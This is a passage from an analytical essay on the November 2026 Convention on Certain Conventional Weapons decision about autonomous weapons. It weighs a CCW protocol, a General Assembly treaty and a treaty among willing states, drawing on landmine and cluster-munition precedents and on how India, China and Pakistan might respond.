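Support for binding rules was broad. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the conference, but JURIST describes the same 98 as states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. A government that is open to negotiations may still refuse the treaty, so the number of firm supporters was probably lower. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement also submitted a paper repeating their call for a binding instrument.

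### What the conference decided

On 21 November, the parties told the expert group to produce an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The group must explain how humanitarian law applies to these weapons and how states should carry it out. It must also consider whether the law needs to be codified and developed, which leaves room for new rules even though the United States and Russia see no need for them. In its 2028 report, the group must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

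This goes further than the previous mandate, which only required the group to formulate elements. The group must now turn those elements into a complete text, and it has two years instead of three. It will meet for only twenty days in all, ten fewer than Peru's chair proposed. The first session opens on 1 March 2027.

The compromise combined Peru's deadline with the American number of meeting days and postponed the question of whether the outcome would be legally binding. That gives any state two chances to block a protocol. The group adopts its report by consensus, so one objection can keep out a recommendation for a protocol. If the recommendation survives, one objection at the parties' meeting in 2028 can stop its adoption. The next review conference is due in 2031, when the United States had wanted the group to report.

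Treaty supporters also had a veto but did not use it. According to Løvold, Stop Killer Robots had urged them in October to reject any mandate without a specified outcome as "a meaningless waste of resources". Vetoing the mandate would have left the CCW without one and given supporters a strong reason to start talks elsewhere. It would also have let the United States and Russia blame supporters for ending the talks. By accepting it, they kept every military power in the talks but made it harder to begin work elsewhere before 2028, because opponents can now say the CCW is already drafting an instrument.

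The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a "significant step forward". According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, but said the large majority in favour had sent a strong signal. Both are accurate, since the parties moved closer to a text but not to a legal duty.

### Who blocked what

CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The United States accepted a drafting mandate as long as it did not have to promise a binding result. Russia argued that existing law already covers the weapons and raised procedural objections.

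The procedural dispute began before the review conference. In September, Russia told the preparatory committee that campaign groups and other non-governmental observers had no automatic right to speak in plenary sessions. It accepted the rules of procedure for that meeting only, on condition that observers avoided accusations against states, and asked the parties to settle the matter before November, according to the United Nations transcript. The review conference then failed to adopt its agenda or its rules of procedure, could not formally review how the convention was working, and dropped part of its final declaration. The final document does not name the objectors or give their reasons. Russia's earlier statements make it the most likely objector to the rules, but it is harder to tell who was responsible for the other failures.

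Procedural delay helps a state that is content with the existing law. In a five-day meeting, every hour spent debating who may speak leaves less time to discuss a mandate. Some diplomats thought Russia was using up time deliberately.

None of these accounts names India, China or Pakistan as having blocked the binding mandate. That is only weak evidence that they supported it, because a state can stay silent when it expects another to object. The result suits India, which had wanted more time to deliberate, and China, which had asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate", but that doesn't show that either caused it.

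Even without the American and Russian objections, full support from India and China would probably not have secured a binding mandate, because Israel and Türkiye also opposed a binding instrument. Support from India and China would have left the opponents more isolated, but Russia has often been willing to object when few other states joined it.

China therefore seems to have benefited from US and Russian opposition, which let it sound willing in Geneva without having to say which weapons it would give up. It was listed among the states willing to have a protocol, but on 29 October it had abstained for the fourth time on the General Assembly's resolution, which now called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations".

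India's part is less clear. It did not join the five states that voted against the October resolution, although that text was much more demanding than the one it had opposed in 2023. It also let the November compromise pass, as every party did. Pakistan gives less reason to suspect sheltering. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a Pakistani paper on the elements of a legal instrument, submitted a year after Pakistan's first detailed proposal. Pakistan had therefore kept pressing for an instrument when no vote required it to.

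### A protocol under the CCW

A CCW protocol needs two kinds of consent. Under current practice, it can be adopted only if no party objects. It then enters into force six months after twenty states have agreed to be bound, and it binds only the states that join. Not all CCW parties have joined the protocol on blinding lasers, for example, which had 111 members in May 2026.

A government that dislikes a protocol could therefore stay out and let others adopt it. Governments that block one anyway must be worried about more than their own legal duties. They may expect allies to refuse joint operations, customers to stop buying their weapons, or critics to treat the protocol as the standard for everyone.

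The last protocol dates from 2003, and the parties have failed to agree on another since. They spent five years on rules for anti-vehicle mines before giving up in 2006. Austria's delegate regretted the failure and said that the rules already worked out should be part of a binding instrument, according to the United Nations record. As with the mine rules, years of technical agreement on the elements could fail to produce a treaty.

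The September drafting shows what kind of text would survive. Under the elements, armed forces should suitably limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and keep a way to stop the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too readily. Stricter provisions, such as those on predictability and traceability, were dropped. Løvold quotes a person familiar with the talks who told the Washington Post that the American and Russian cuts were "death by a thousand paper cuts".

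Article 8 offers only a partial way around the veto. A majority of parties can call a conference, but the conference must adopt a protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", which governments adopted by consensus in 1980. Opponents would argue that consensus still applies. Supporters could reply that the word "consensus" doesn't appear in the article, but they would begin the negotiations with a legal dispute.

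### Negotiations ordered by the General Assembly

The Assembly could convene a treaty conference by vote, and no single state could stop it. The October 2026 resolution had a wide majority, with 163 states in favour and five opposed, but it kept the negotiations in Geneva. South Africa, Germany, Japan and South Korea all favour the CCW as the forum, and some governments would not support moving the talks.

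The Assembly has bypassed India's veto before. In August 1996, India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty at the Conference on Disarmament. Australia took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it the next month by 158 votes to 3. India voted against it, never signed, and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. This may help explain why India worries about "parallel mandates". It also shows that a majority can adopt a treaty without the consent of the state it most wants to bind.

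The Arms Trade Treaty offers a more hopeful precedent. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it in March 2013 at a conference that required consensus, but the General Assembly adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. China abstained and then joined the treaty in 2020, so a Chinese abstention in the General Assembly does not rule out joining later.

The strength of an autonomous weapons treaty would depend on the voting rules the Assembly set for its conference. If two thirds of the states could adopt the text, as in the 2017 negotiations on the nuclear ban, they could restore the language on predictability and traceability and perhaps prohibit weapons that target people. If the rules required consensus to reassure India and China, the treaty would probably end up close to the CCW draft.

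Pakistan would find this route easier to accept than a treaty made outside the UN, which it opposes on principle. Egypt and Nigeria would gain a full vote, which they lack in the CCW. Egypt told the First Committee in October that negotiations should end "within a fixed, determined timeframe". The November mandate sets such a timeframe only for the drafting.

### A treaty among willing states

A group of governments could also negotiate on its own, as others did on landmines and cluster munitions. They would need only one another's consent. In November 2006, after the CCW failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate on cluster munitions, Norway invited interested states to Oslo. They adopted a ban in May 2008.

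A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could contain a strict standard of human control and a ban on targeting people, because the governments most opposed to those rules would not be in the negotiations to remove them. However, the treaty's first members would own few of the weapons.

The following estimates assume that each government acts as it has on earlier treaties and in the current talks.

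| State | CCW protocol | Treaty through the General Assembly | Treaty among willing states |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Might join if it restricts weapons more than it bans them | Would probably stay out | Would stay out |
| China | Would join a very narrow ban | Would probably stay out at first | Would stay out |
| Pakistan | Would probably join if India did | Would take part, but might not join without India | Would probably stay out |
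| Brazil | Would join | Would probably join | Uncertain |
| South Africa | Would join | Would probably join, despite preferring the CCW | Would probably join |
| Nigeria | Would first have to ratify the CCW | Would probably join | Would probably join |
| Egypt | Would first have to ratify the CCW | Would take part, but might not join | Would probably stay out |
| Sierra Leone | Would join | Would join | Would join |

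Brazil is listed as uncertain in the last column because it stayed out of the cluster munitions ban, partly over the choice of forum. Its absence would hurt a treaty among willing states because, of the supporters among these eight, it has the strongest combination of arms industry and diplomatic influence.

### Weak rules that include the military powers

Singapore and Japan have a serious case for wanting rules that the main military powers accept, because most of the harm from autonomous weapons will come from the armies that have them. If India, China, Russia and the United States all had to limit where a weapon searches and for how long, that modest duty could protect more civilians than a total ban that bound only states without such weapons.

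Such a duty could also last longer. Soldiers have a stronger reason to follow a rule when the enemy must follow it too, and a government can justify a limit to its generals when other states share it. Once the rule exists, military lawyers write it into manuals and officials write it into contracts with manufacturers. States can later tighten it, as they did with the CCW's mine protocol in 1996.

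A treaty that leaves out the main powers may also put the states that join at a disadvantage. 日本時事新聞 makes this argument for Japan, which could be bound while China, North Korea and Russia were free to build whatever autonomous weapons they liked. A government in that position might refuse to join, or leave when it felt threatened.

### Strong rules that leave them out

Others argue that weak rules may add nothing to existing law. A protocol that repeats the ban on indiscriminate attacks, for example, binds armies to a duty they already have. It could even do harm, because a government could describe a dangerous weapon as compliant with the protocol. A weak text is also hard to improve when every change needs the consent of the states that weakened it.

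A strong treaty, by contrast, can affect states that never join. Companies that make the weapons may lose customers and investors, allies may refuse to store or transport them, and officials may have to explain why they still want weapons most of the world has banned. The treaty also stays open, so a new government can join without renegotiating it.

Every year spent persuading reluctant states also gives armies more time to buy autonomous weapons and build their plans around them. ICRC's *Advocacy paper* describes these weapons as "already a reality" and warns that those who use them probably won't know who or what the weapons will hit. On the third day of the review conference, ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) again warned governments to act now to preserve meaningful human control.

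### What landmines and cluster munitions show

The landmine ban changed the behaviour of some states that never joined it. More than fifty countries once made anti-personnel mines, and only about a dozen still do or reserve the right to. The United States never joined, but it stopped making them in 1997, and its forces are known to have used only one mine in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. Campaigners who track the weapons recorded more than 9,000 casualties in 1999 and fewer than 3,500 in 2013.

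The landmine ban only partly explains the restraint in using mines. The Cold War had also ended, donors paid for clearance, and the American military had alternatives to mines. The restraint weakened when a large war began. Russia has laid mines across Ukraine, the United States agreed in 2024 to supply Ukraine with them, and recorded casualties had risen back above 5,700 by 2023.

The ban on cluster munitions had a similar effect. Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, saying the political environment had made it hard to get approval for foreign sales. Yet in 2023 the United States, which is outside the treaty, began sending its existing stocks to Ukraine, although Britain, Canada and many other allies belong to it. Stigma had helped end American production, but it did not stop the weapons from being used in a war that the United States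 considered urgent.

India and Pakistan are the most relevant test, because both stayed out of the landmine ban but joined the CCW's weaker mine protocol. After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, India laid perhaps two million mines along the border, and Pakistan laid mines too. Neither the ban nor the protocol stopped them, but the protocol required both armies to mark and fence their minefields and clear them afterwards. This gave limited protection, as mines still killed and injured many soldiers and farmers.

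The weaker protocol also had some effect on China, which destroyed more than a million old mines that did not meet the protocol's standards. So the record for India, China and Pakistan supports the inclusive view better than the stricter one. The United States, which had many allies in the treaties and a public debate about the weapons, responded more to outside pressure.

States may abandon strong treaty rules when they feel threatened by a country that never accepted them. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine ban between December 2025 and February 2026, and Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions ban in March 2025. These governments had supported the rules for years but left because they feared an invasion by Russia, which had joined neither ban.

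But the withdrawals don't prove that weaker, inclusive rules would have worked. Russia has been a party to the amended mine protocol since 2005 and has still used mines in ways that endangered civilians. The five states that left the ban remain bound by that protocol, so they still have to record their minefields and protect civilians from them. Some protection therefore remained after they left the ban, which is an argument for pursuing both strategies.

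In 2011 the United States, Russia, China and India supported a CCW protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. About fifty states, many of them members of the stricter Convention on Cluster Munitions, rejected it because it would have appeared to approve of newer ones. As a result, the main holders have no specific treaty limits on these weapons. The protocol might have led them to destroy large old stocks, but it would still have allowed Russia to use its newer munitions in Ukraine.

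Autonomous weapons differ from mines in two ways that make outside pressure less effective. Anyone can see that a mine has blown up a farmer, while investigators may never learn whether a person or a program chose a drone's target. Armies could also replace most mines with other weapons, but many expect autonomy to become central to how they fight. The difficulty of telling who chose a target weakens inclusive rules as well, since members could break them without anyone noticing.

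### What might win over the hedgers

The easiest concession to make is a clause protecting civilian research and trade. India, China and Brazil have all asked for one, and it would do civilians almost no harm if it still allowed governments to refuse exports of targeting software for weapons. It would also help show whether concern about access to technology was keeping India and China from supporting a ban. If they still refused a ban after getting the clause, they must have another reason for objecting.

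A transition period would probably attract India, China and Pakistan. The amended mine protocol let states delay some technical requirements for nine years, and China and Pakistan both used that option. Nine years would be far too long for weapons whose software changes every few months. Armies could buy, use and wear out a whole generation of drones before the rules applied. Two or three years would give armies time to change software and training without delaying the rules for so long.

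Negotiators could also restrict weapons like the Harpy without banning them. India might accept limits on the area, time and type of target more readily than a rule that a person must approve each attack. A tight limit on the search area might protect civilians almost as well as human approval in an empty desert, but not in a city, where a radar or vehicle can stand next to an apartment block and nobody would check before the strike. Brazil's idea of stricter rules for populated areas would reduce that risk but take away some of the freedom India wants.

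An exception for defence against incoming missiles and drones would reassure every navy with automatic guns. It would do little to weaken binding limits if it covered only objects in flight with nobody on board. If it covered "defensive" weapons in general, it could allow armed sensors that shoot at people crossing a border, one of the uses campaigners most want to prevent.

China might accept a duty to be able to stop a weapon "where feasible", as in the September elements. That qualification would let a swarm keep attacking after an enemy had jammed its radio link. Stopping the attack matters most then, because the crew can no longer update the drones if civilians enter the area. A stricter rule would require the drones to break off the attack when they lost contact, which China would probably reject. Accepting China's five-part definition would weaken protection even more.

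Letting each state decide how to exercise human control would make a text easier for China, India and Russia to accept, but it would leave no common standard for judging them. Negotiators could partly address this by requiring governments to publish their rules and record who authorised each use of an autonomous weapon.

Pakistan's main concern is India, and a condition that both countries must join would address that concern, but it could also delay a treaty for decades. The nuclear test ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states, including India and Pakistan, ratify it, and after thirty years it is still not in force. The CCW offers a less drastic form of reciprocity, because its protocols bind members only in their dealings with one another. Pakistan could join first without being bound in a war with India, but the protocol would not protect civilians on that border until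 India joined too.
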